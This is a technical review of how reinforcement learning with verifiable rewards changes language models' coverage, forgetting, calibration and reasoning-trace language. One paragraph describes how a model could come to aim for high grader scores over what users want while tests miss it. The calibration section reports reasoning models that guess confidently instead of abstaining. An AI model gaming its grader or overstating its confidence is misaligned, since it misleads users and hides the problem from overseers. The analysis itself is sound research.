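Adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$ left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty is meant to preserve the base model's range. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's also closed only part of the gap, so lower entropy does not fully explain it.

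The trained models solved few problems that their starting models had not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, meaning they resembled answers the base model already tends to write, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

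"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Imitation did not have this limit in the paper's tests. A 7B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem ($k$) tested.

The main counterexample is *ProRL* (2025), from the Nvidia team behind *Scaling Up RL*. It uses the recipe described earlier, with about 16,000 GPU-hours of training, a small KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. According to the summary in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach, and it improved most where the starting model struggled.

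The two designs differ in so many ways that neither result refutes the other. Nvidia trained for longer, on more kinds of task, with resets, and started from a model already trained on R1's reasoning. That starting point can't fully explain the different results, because Yue and colleagues saw coverage narrow in DeepCoder-14B, a programming model that was also first trained to imitate R1.

### One success in eight attempts

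Coverage can keep falling after accuracy has stopped improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on about 7,500 competition problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem and received +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The table gives averages over two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

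| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, accuracy rose by 0.4 points while coverage fell by 4.6 points. The success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% over the same period, so the model was still improving, but mainly on problems it had already seen.

Yuan and colleagues explain the loss by asking which training problems could still add to coverage. Suppose a problem yields one correct answer in eight. If its true success rate is 1/8, then

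$$\text{pass@}256=1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256}\approx 1-1.4\times10^{-15}$$

Further training on that problem can raise its pass@256 only negligibly. A small increase in the success rate $p$ raises pass@$k$ by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. At $k=256$, this factor is 256 when $p=0$ and about $4\times10^{-13}$ when $p=1/8$. Standard training still keeps updating on such problems, and each update concentrates probability on the answers the policy already gives most often. Because all problems share the same weights, these updates can also make rare solutions to other problems rarer.

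One success in eight attempts doesn't prove that the true success rate is 1/8. A problem with a true rate of 1% produces at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%. If every success rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight would be 99.9%. That assumption is optimistic for hard problems, but the argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

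Eight failures say much less. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% still gives eight wrong answers 87% of the time. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that coverage losses concentrate on problems of this kind, which the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated sampling. In most groups GRPO sees no correct answer to reinforce, while updates on easier problems continue to move the weights. (Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, despite a longer run, so they should not count as an independent replication.)

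Yuan and colleagues tested their explanation by training the model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts. Every sampled answer to such a problem is wrong, so training can only make those answers less likely and leave more probability for others. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

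Their full method gives most weight to the unsolved problems and ignores those with four or more successes. After training, its pass@256 was 81.1% on MinervaMath and 78.5% on OlympiadBench, compared with 80.9% and 78.5% for the base model, so it prevented the loss on those benchmarks but added almost nothing. On the 2025 AIME it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was lower than GRPO's, at 37.1% compared with 39.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

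### Problems gained and problems lost

Because an average can hide gains behind larger losses, Yuan and colleagues followed 976 held-out problems individually under standard training. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. The trained model solved 70 of those 265 at epoch 2 but only 38 by epoch 20. It also failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem with a constant success rate of 1% yields no correct answer in 256 attempts about 8% of the time. A stricter count includes only problems with five or more correct answers in one set of 256 attempts and none in the other. If success rates never changed, each problem would have at most about a 1% chance of counting as a loss, and the same for a gain, whatever its success rate. We would therefore expect at most nine of each among 976 problems. At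 epoch 20 there were 32 losses and three gains, so many of the losses must be real, while chance could account for all the gains. Yuan and colleagues' counts are weak evidence for their claim that standard training adds ability which the average conceals, though the claim may be right.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report clearer gains. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, and drew 1,024 answers per test problem from each model before and after training. The test problems included BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the training data did not cover, in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

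| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3% | 82.7% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 27.8% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
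| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons and rose in both BoxNet comparisons. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 and its rise on AIME 2025 each come from only two problems. On the 2024 test, the base model solved one problem three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. On the 2025 test, the base model solved neither problem, while the trained model solved one once and the other 24 times. Cheng and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.5 for each year's change, so differences of this size would be common even if training had no effect.

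Some changes on individual problems are far too large to be luck. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma went from no correct answers in 1,024 attempts to 749 after training. Its true success rate before training was very probably below 0.29%, so training very probably multiplied it by at least 250. In one pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues compared, the original model delivered only the red box, while the trained model made the required intermediate move and delivered all three boxes.

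A loss of similar size appeared when they added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data. One test problem asks for the sum of all pairwise differences among up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. After training, every program the model wrote exceeded the time limit. Because the base model solved this problem so often, Zhou's account of rare solutions slipping below the sampling limit can't explain every loss. Across 377 programming problems, the trained model failed on 22 that the base model had solved and solved 12 that the base model had not, while pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

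Accuracy can also fall while coverage rises, as it did for Gemma on BoxNet. After training, Gemma gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the 16 puzzles it could already solve, but gave 1,011 correct answers on 14 puzzles it had not solved before.

### How training on one problem changes the approach to another

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods Qwen used to solve problems before and after mathematics training. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from each version and had a language model group them by main method, ignoring differences in wording and arithmetic. The mean number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the decrease. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, in eight, six and two of its answers, while the trained model used the most common of these in all 16.

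At the same time, 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that was absent from the 16 base samples for the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. The share of answers that followed a new route is at most 12.7%, and probably well below that. A route that the base model takes 10% of the time is missing from 16 samples about 19% of the time, so a second batch of base answers would also contain some routes absent from the first.

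To explain how training on mathematics can help with one unrelated task and hurt another, Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their model, the policy chooses a strategy from features of the prompt, so an update on one problem also changes the choice on problems with overlapping features. They prove that for a new prompt $x'$ and training prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the probability of a strategy $z$ after training satisfies

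$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\pi_t$ is the trained policy and $c(x',x_i)$ measures how far the features of the two prompts overlap. In words, the new prompt inherits the base model's preferences, multiplied by whatever training did to each strategy on similar problems.

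Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose algebra or exhaustive search on each of ten training problems, training raises the probability of algebra to 90% on each, and each training problem has an overlap of 1 with a new problem. The odds of algebra over search on the new problem then rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. If only search solves the new problem, the trained model won't solve it in any realistic number of attempts. If only algebra solves it, and the base model would have tried algebra once in a million attempts, the trained model tries it 99.97% of the time.

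As the KL penalty approaches zero, the policy for the new prompt approaches the base model restricted to the strategies with the most support from similar training problems. This resembles the base model conditioned on correctness, except that the remaining strategies depend on the training problems and may not be the ones that solve the new problem.

A second theorem applies this to coverage. With $N$ attempts, coverage depends mostly on problems with a success rate near $1/N$. Raising a problem's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 lifts its pass@1024 from about 10% to nearly 100% but adds less than one percentage point to its pass@1.

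The theorems show that coverage can widen or narrow without any new strategy. They can't show that real training creates no new strategies, because the model's strategies and prompt features are fixed from the start. The model also assumes that training prompts share no features, which simplifies the proof but doesn't describe mathematics problems.

### Reweighting or new ability

The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights the prior is almost impossible to refute if taken literally. A language model ordinarily gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so any solution a trained model writes was already possible for the base model. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Qu proposes asking instead whether the base model can produce a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts,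 and whether it can carry out each component skill separately.

If the base model has the skills a problem requires and can combine them, reinforcement learning only has to make the solution more frequent, and pass@1 should rise much more than coverage. Most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics results fit this description. If the model has the skills but almost never combines them, training could produce something that deserves to be called new. Suppose a solution has ten independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Every step is already in the prior, but the model would complete the solution only once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare to find by sampling. Training on easier problems might raise each step to 90%, and the whole solution would then succeed 35% of the time.

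Some experiments support this. Qu describes 2025 work by a different Yuan and colleagues, who taught models functions $f$ and $g$ separately and withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models the combination, and the skill transferred to new settings. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, checkpoints that performed every component reliably could still fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution during training, because there was then nothing to reinforce. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations made the later reinforcement learning effective.

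The evidence therefore suggests that in runs of a few hundred steps, on mathematics that the base model can often solve with many attempts, training mostly redistributes probability among existing solutions and loses some of them. This is a narrower claim than either side has made. Yue and colleagues' stronger claim, that the base model is an upper bound, doesn't fit the BoxNet puzzle, where the success rate rose from zero to 73%. Calling that change reweighting is mathematically defensible, but a user who could not get a correct plan in 1,024 attempts now gets one in most attempts.

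Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that coverage can also fall after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. They trained small models to trace a path through a branching graph where nothing at the first branch indicated the right direction. As training continued, pass@1 rose while pass@$k$ at large $k$ first rose and then fell, and the models became equally confident in right and wrong branches. When the examples listed the same paths backwards, from the target to the source, the models did not have to guess and coverage stayed near 100%. Reinforcement learning on the two versions produced the same contrast.

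Nguyen and colleagues partly restored the lost coverage without retraining, by forcing the model to begin its answers with different tokens. They infer that training had suppressed the alternatives rather than erased them. A narrower range of outputs explains this better than lost knowledge does, although they tested recovery on supervised models.

### Guesses and memorized answers

Pass@$k$ counts any correct answer, even a lucky guess. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Guessing is even more effective on multiple-choice tests, where 16 random guesses among four options include the correct one 99% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen's pass@1024 fell from 100% to 97.5% after mathematics training. The drop could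 simply mean that the trained model had stopped guessing on a few questions.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the grade-school set GSM8K, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that a model could guess without reasoning, this was true for five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to give the base model much of an advantage, but the AIME samples are tiny.

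"Valid reasoning" is also a matter of judgement. They print, as an example of correct reasoning, a base model's answer to a problem about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. The model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two mistakes cancel and it arrives at the correct answer of 73. Tu and colleagues note that metrics which require valid reasoning as well as a correct answer often show larger gains from reinforcement learning than pass@$k$ does.

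Guessing is less of a problem on programming tests, since a guessed program almost never passes every unit test. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on these tests, which is better evidence than the AIME curves that base models can solve more problems.

Contamination is harder to rule out. If a benchmark's problems and answers appeared in the pretraining text, the base model may recall an answer in at least one of 1,024 samples, and its coverage will look like broad reasoning ability. Training could also raise pass@1 by making the recall more reliable. Tu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models only part of a problem. They report that several widely cited gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared under matched sampling budgets, prompts and dataset versions, with contaminated benchmarks treated as tests of memory. BoxNet is less likely to be contaminated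 because a program generates its puzzles.

### How short these runs are

Apart from Nvidia's, these training runs were brief. Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run lasted 450 steps of 1,024 answers each, or about 460,000 answers. Cheng and colleagues' run used about 1.6 million, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero, a far larger model. Yuan and colleagues' run would have taken about $2\times10^{20}$ FLOP even if every answer had reached the 3,072-token limit. Epoch AI's estimate for R1's reinforcement learning is nearly 3,000 times larger.

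Extrapolating that far could understate or overstate the loss of coverage. In Yue and colleagues' run, coverage was still falling at the last checkpoint, and faster than at the start, so a much longer run of the same kind might lose much more. But their run repeated the same 2,000 problems, and Yuan and colleagues' run repeated 7,500, which encourages a model to settle on one answer to each. A large developer can keep adding new and harder problems, which the model rarely solves at first and on which coverage can still grow.

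## Tests of what is forgotten

Most of the problems in repeated-sampling studies resemble the training problems. To find out whether a model has also lost unrelated skills and knowledge, researchers test it on subjects that the training did not cover, both before and after training. In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but nearly all the training runs are short.

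### Learning one task without losing others

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught the small language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers.

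A method can appear to forget less because it learned less, so a fair comparison has to hold the gain on the new task fixed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), varying the settings, and found the best old-task score each method reached at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, old-task scores barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on old ones. Repeating the chemistry SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters did not improve the trade-off.

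The best predictor of forgetting was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task. Calculating it doesn't require listing and testing every old skill. The usual KL penalty swaps the two models, giving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The predictor is more sensitive to abandoned behaviour than that penalty because it becomes infinite if the trained model can no longer give an answer that the starting model could.

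Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy problem to establish the relation between KL divergence and forgetting, because they needed about 500 trained networks and checkpoints per method. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothes and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothes. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

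Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy problem to test whether small KL or reinforcement learning itself protects old skills. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct answers that was closest to the starting network's distribution. Like Dymetman's filtered model, it keeps the network's proportions among the correct digits. Networks trained with SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the examples usually used for SFT cause the forgetting, though it comes from a three-layer network, not a language model.

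### Why on-policy training finds nearby solutions

Training on examples from another source can move a model far from its original policy. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 40%. If a teacher's solution has a probability of one in 10,000 under the model, imitating it perfectly moves the policy $\ln 10{,}000\approx9.2$ nats, measured as the KL divergence of the new policy from the original. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already writes. Keeping just the correct ones would give A 67% and B 33%. This policy is 0.51 nats from the original, the smallest distance for any policy that is always correct.

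Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for certain families of policies, repeatedly conditioning the current policy on success and then fitting the policy to the result leads to the nearest perfect policy. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally belong to these families.

Real gradient steps also move the policy towards whichever correct answer it samples more often. In the idealized dynamics of Sinha and colleagues, with the wrong answers treated as one outcome, the example reaches 99% accuracy with A at about 88% and B at 11%. This policy is 0.59 nats from the starting policy, only slightly farther than the nearest policy with perfect accuracy, but B has lost nearly half its original probability. A model can therefore lose coverage on the training task while forgetting little else.

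Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it makes wrong answers less likely. To separate this effect from that of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO and a simpler on-policy method that learned only from correct answers both forgot little. SFT and SimPO, an offline method that does use wrong answers, both forgot more. The difference in forgetting therefore came from the on-policy data rather than the use of wrong answers.

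Later theory supports part of this account. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that SFT on new data alone, at its optimum, gives old behaviour no probability, while mixing in a share $\lambda$ of old examples keeps its probability at $\lambda$. In the paper's model of reinforcement learning, old behaviour survives. However, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the SFT and reinforcement learning analyses also assume different targets, and that the reinforcement learning target already includes the old behaviour. The reinforcement learning result therefore describes training with a KL penalty better than the unpenalized runs in *RL's Razor*.

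### Mathematics training and other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 published reasoning models with the models they started from. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, models trained with supervised fine-tuning usually got worse, while those trained with reinforcement learning usually improved. The exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, the largest reinforcement learning model in the comparison, which declined slightly.

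In a controlled test, versions of Qwen3-14B-Base were trained on 47,000 mathematics problems. One received reinforcement learning based on its final answers, with no KL penalty. The others imitated correct solutions that a larger Qwen3 model wrote with its extended reasoning mode on or off. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
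|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT, extended reasoning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT, no extended reasoning | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The reinforcement learning model also stayed closer to the base model. On the instruction-following test IFEval, its KL divergence was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for SFT without extended reasoning.

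I don't think the last column shows how much knowledge SFT destroyed. The base model scored 10% on CoQA, whose questions are about a passage in the prompt, and SFT with extended reasoning lowered that to 1.7%. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether text contains a hallucination, the same model scored 2.3%, although guessing yes or no would score about 50%. Such low scores are more likely to come from answers in the wrong format than from forgotten facts. Formatting may also explain some of the gains from reinforcement learning.

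The training settings also favoured reinforcement learning. Its learning rate was $10^{-6}$, while SFT's was fifty times higher. Reinforcement learning made about four times as many updates, but SFT could still move each weight roughly twelve times as far. The learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues tested overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods and still found a difference in forgetting.

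### Replications and exceptions

*TMS* (2026) again found that methods that moved the model further from its base caused more forgetting, and that GRPO moved it little and caused little forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence did not fully predict the forgetting.

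*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a paper on methods for teaching models new facts, challenges the KL relation more seriously. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on the other, BioASQ, it often went with less forgetting of instruction following. Each correlation uses only six points and none of the methods was reinforcement learning, so the study mainly shows that the relation may not hold for every kind of training.

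Reinforcement learning can also cause clear losses. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning rewards alone. Its performance on a perception task fell by 7%, and it was already well behind the starting model after 100 iterations. They note that an ordinary KL penalty applies only to the prompts in the current task, so it does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. The APO experiment with a smaller vision-language model suggested that such a penalty can still help. When Phan, Yang and colleagues mixed general data into the training, with weights that adapted to how fast the model was learning each objective, performance on the perception task rose by 2% instead of falling.

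### Counting answers one by one

An average score can hide forgetting, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many answers change from right to wrong. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly before training and 72 after. If 14 answers changed from wrong to right, 12 must have changed from right to wrong.

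Some of those 12 were probably lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among $k$ options, the corrected share of forgotten answers is

$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\left(F-\frac{(1-a_{\text{pre}})(1-a_{\text{post}})}{k-1},\;0\right)$$

where $F$ is the share that turned from right to wrong and $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. Here the correction is $0.30\times0.28/3=2.8\%$, which leaves 9.2 forgotten answers. By the same reasoning, the model truly knew about 60 answers before training, so it lost 15% of them while its average rose.

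Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 subjects. Reasoning training that started from base models greatly improved mathematics and logic and generally caused little forgetting, but forgetting was moderate for general knowledge (around 15% of questions) and high for culture. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with GRPO, forgot a lot in many categories. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that the main cause was that it followed the prompt poorly, sometimes producing random multilingual text. Some coding models refused to choose a lettered option and gave a number instead. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that when an answer is counted as forgotten, the model may still have the knowledge but no longer produce it when asked.

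They group SFT and reinforcement learning together because they saw similar forgetting from both. This finding is compatible with *RL's Razor*, since they compared finished models with different data and several stages of training. It suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less in practice than in controlled experiments.

The correction for guessing doesn't fully account for random variation in a model's answers. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, testing it twice without changing it will show 16% of answers turning from right to wrong. The correction removes only 1.3 of those 16 percentage points. Few models are equally unsure of every answer, but testing the original model twice would give a better baseline than assuming it either knows each answer or guesses.

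The same weakness affects evidence that models forget problems they were trained on. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with GRPO and returned to problems on which every sampled answer had once been correct. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), at least one answer was now wrong. But with eight answers per problem, a model with a constant 97% success rate would also give at least one wrong answer in 22% of reviews.

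A controlled comparison in the same study is more convincing. Starting from one checkpoint, Qin and colleagues had the model review mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 training steps. The longer they waited, the further retention fell below the level achieved with immediate review. Problems the model always solves contribute no reward gradient, so nothing corrects the damage when updates on other problems change the shared weights. Using about 2% of training prompts for review raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1%.

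### Which weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in most of the models they examined, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% or more. Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged. When they repeated two training runs but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same models. They suggest that this sparsity may help explain why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities.

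Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a format with about three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. A weight has to change by more than roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02 and a typical learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, that takes about 26 updates in the same direction. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format and got the same performance with no sparsity.

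Rounding does not explain where the visible changes occur. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. The weights that changed overlapped more than expected by chance. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided the directions that contribute most to each weight matrix, while SFT altered them. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two reinforcement learning models were nearly orthogonal. This is compatible with the overlap, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

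Longer training changes more weights. Three of the models Zhu and colleagues compared came from shorter runs, which left 46% to 54% of the weights unchanged. Nvidia's two long runs, of the kind described in *Scaling Up RL*, left 38% and 36% unchanged. Those runs also used more varied data, but Zhu and colleagues saw the share of changed weights grow within a single run as well. This doesn't show that Nvidia's models forgot more, since the size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in *RL's Razor*, but it does mean that a small share of changed weights in a short run is weak evidence about a long one.

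### Calibration and abstention

A model may keep its factual knowledge but become worse at identifying questions it can't answer. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Tu and colleagues compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models on factual questions. They counted the questions that got no usable answer and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident and right 20% of the time has an error of 0.60. The last two columns cover only questions that all the compared models attempted.

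| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on R1's reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT on R1's reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
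| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Abstention nearly disappeared in every reasoning model. SFT alone had almost the same effect as reinforcement learning, so the loss comes from reasoning training in general, at least at these sizes. Calibration got worse in the Qwen models but improved considerably in R1. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made token probabilities a poorer guide to correctness, but the R1 result suggests this may not apply to larger models. R1 also had supervised training, however, which could explain the difference.

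How often a model abstains depends on how the designers score abstention. When Che and colleagues deducted points for wrong answers, the model stopped answering altogether.

### From short runs to long ones

In Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the language models went through each dataset once. Huan and colleagues' controlled run trained only on mathematics, for 140 steps and with about 1.1 million answers, roughly a fifth of R1-Zero's total. There are several reasons to doubt that longer and broader training would cause as little forgetting.

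Even the nearest policy that is always correct can still be far from the starting model. The distance is 0.69 nats if the starting model already succeeds half the time, but 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. As developers move on to harder problems, even the most conservative training has to change the model more.

The theorem in *RL's Razor* also measures distance from the start of a single task. A developer who trains on mathematics, then code, then computer use begins each stage with the model from the previous one. Even if each stage finds the solution nearest its own starting point, the final model could end up far from the base model. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) tested sequences of this kind on robot-control models and found little forgetting when on-policy training was combined with extensive pretraining and a low-rank adapter. Removing any one of the three brought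 catastrophic forgetting back. Training runs for large language models often update every weight instead of using an adapter.

Tests of skill would also miss a change in goals. A model that had come to aim for high scores from the grader instead of what its users want would still answer history questions correctly. It would also behave as before on any training task where the grader rewards what users want, so the KL divergence that predicts forgetting would be close to zero on those tasks.

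## Language drift in reasoning traces

Skill tests also miss language drift in reasoning traces because they score only final answers. Mixed languages, odd word use and illegible text cause different problems. Someone who reads only Greek can't fully follow a trace that switches from Greek to English, but the trace is still in ordinary human language.

### Why the wording can change

A reward for the final answer favours a wording in the trace only indirectly, when answers that use it succeed more often. Suppose a model reasons about Ukrainian questions in English with probability $p$ and in Ukrainian the rest of the time, and succeeds at rates $r_E$ and $r_U$. If each language counts as one outcome in the idealized dynamics of Sinha and colleagues, then

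$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=2p(1-p)(r_E-r_U)$$

If English works better, its share grows, but the growth is slow while the model rarely uses English. If both languages work equally well, the reward doesn't favour either on average. Sampling noise can still shift the mix, and nothing restores it unless training includes a KL penalty or some other term that favours the original wording.

An odd word or a run of gibberish can likewise spread because it helps, or merely because it happened to appear in successful answers. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that traces mixed languages while final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, as one would expect from an outcome-based reward. Mixing also increased with task difficulty.

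### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages

The best-known case of language drift is R1-Zero, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two. The reward depended only on the answer and the tags around the reasoning.

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it then added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the intended language. For an English question, a trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words would score 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, so if a correct answer receives 1, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the intended language gets the same total reward as a correct answer reasoned entirely in another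 language.

The developers tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward as without it, and coding scores were slightly worse. The developers accepted the lower coding scores because people find the output easier to read.

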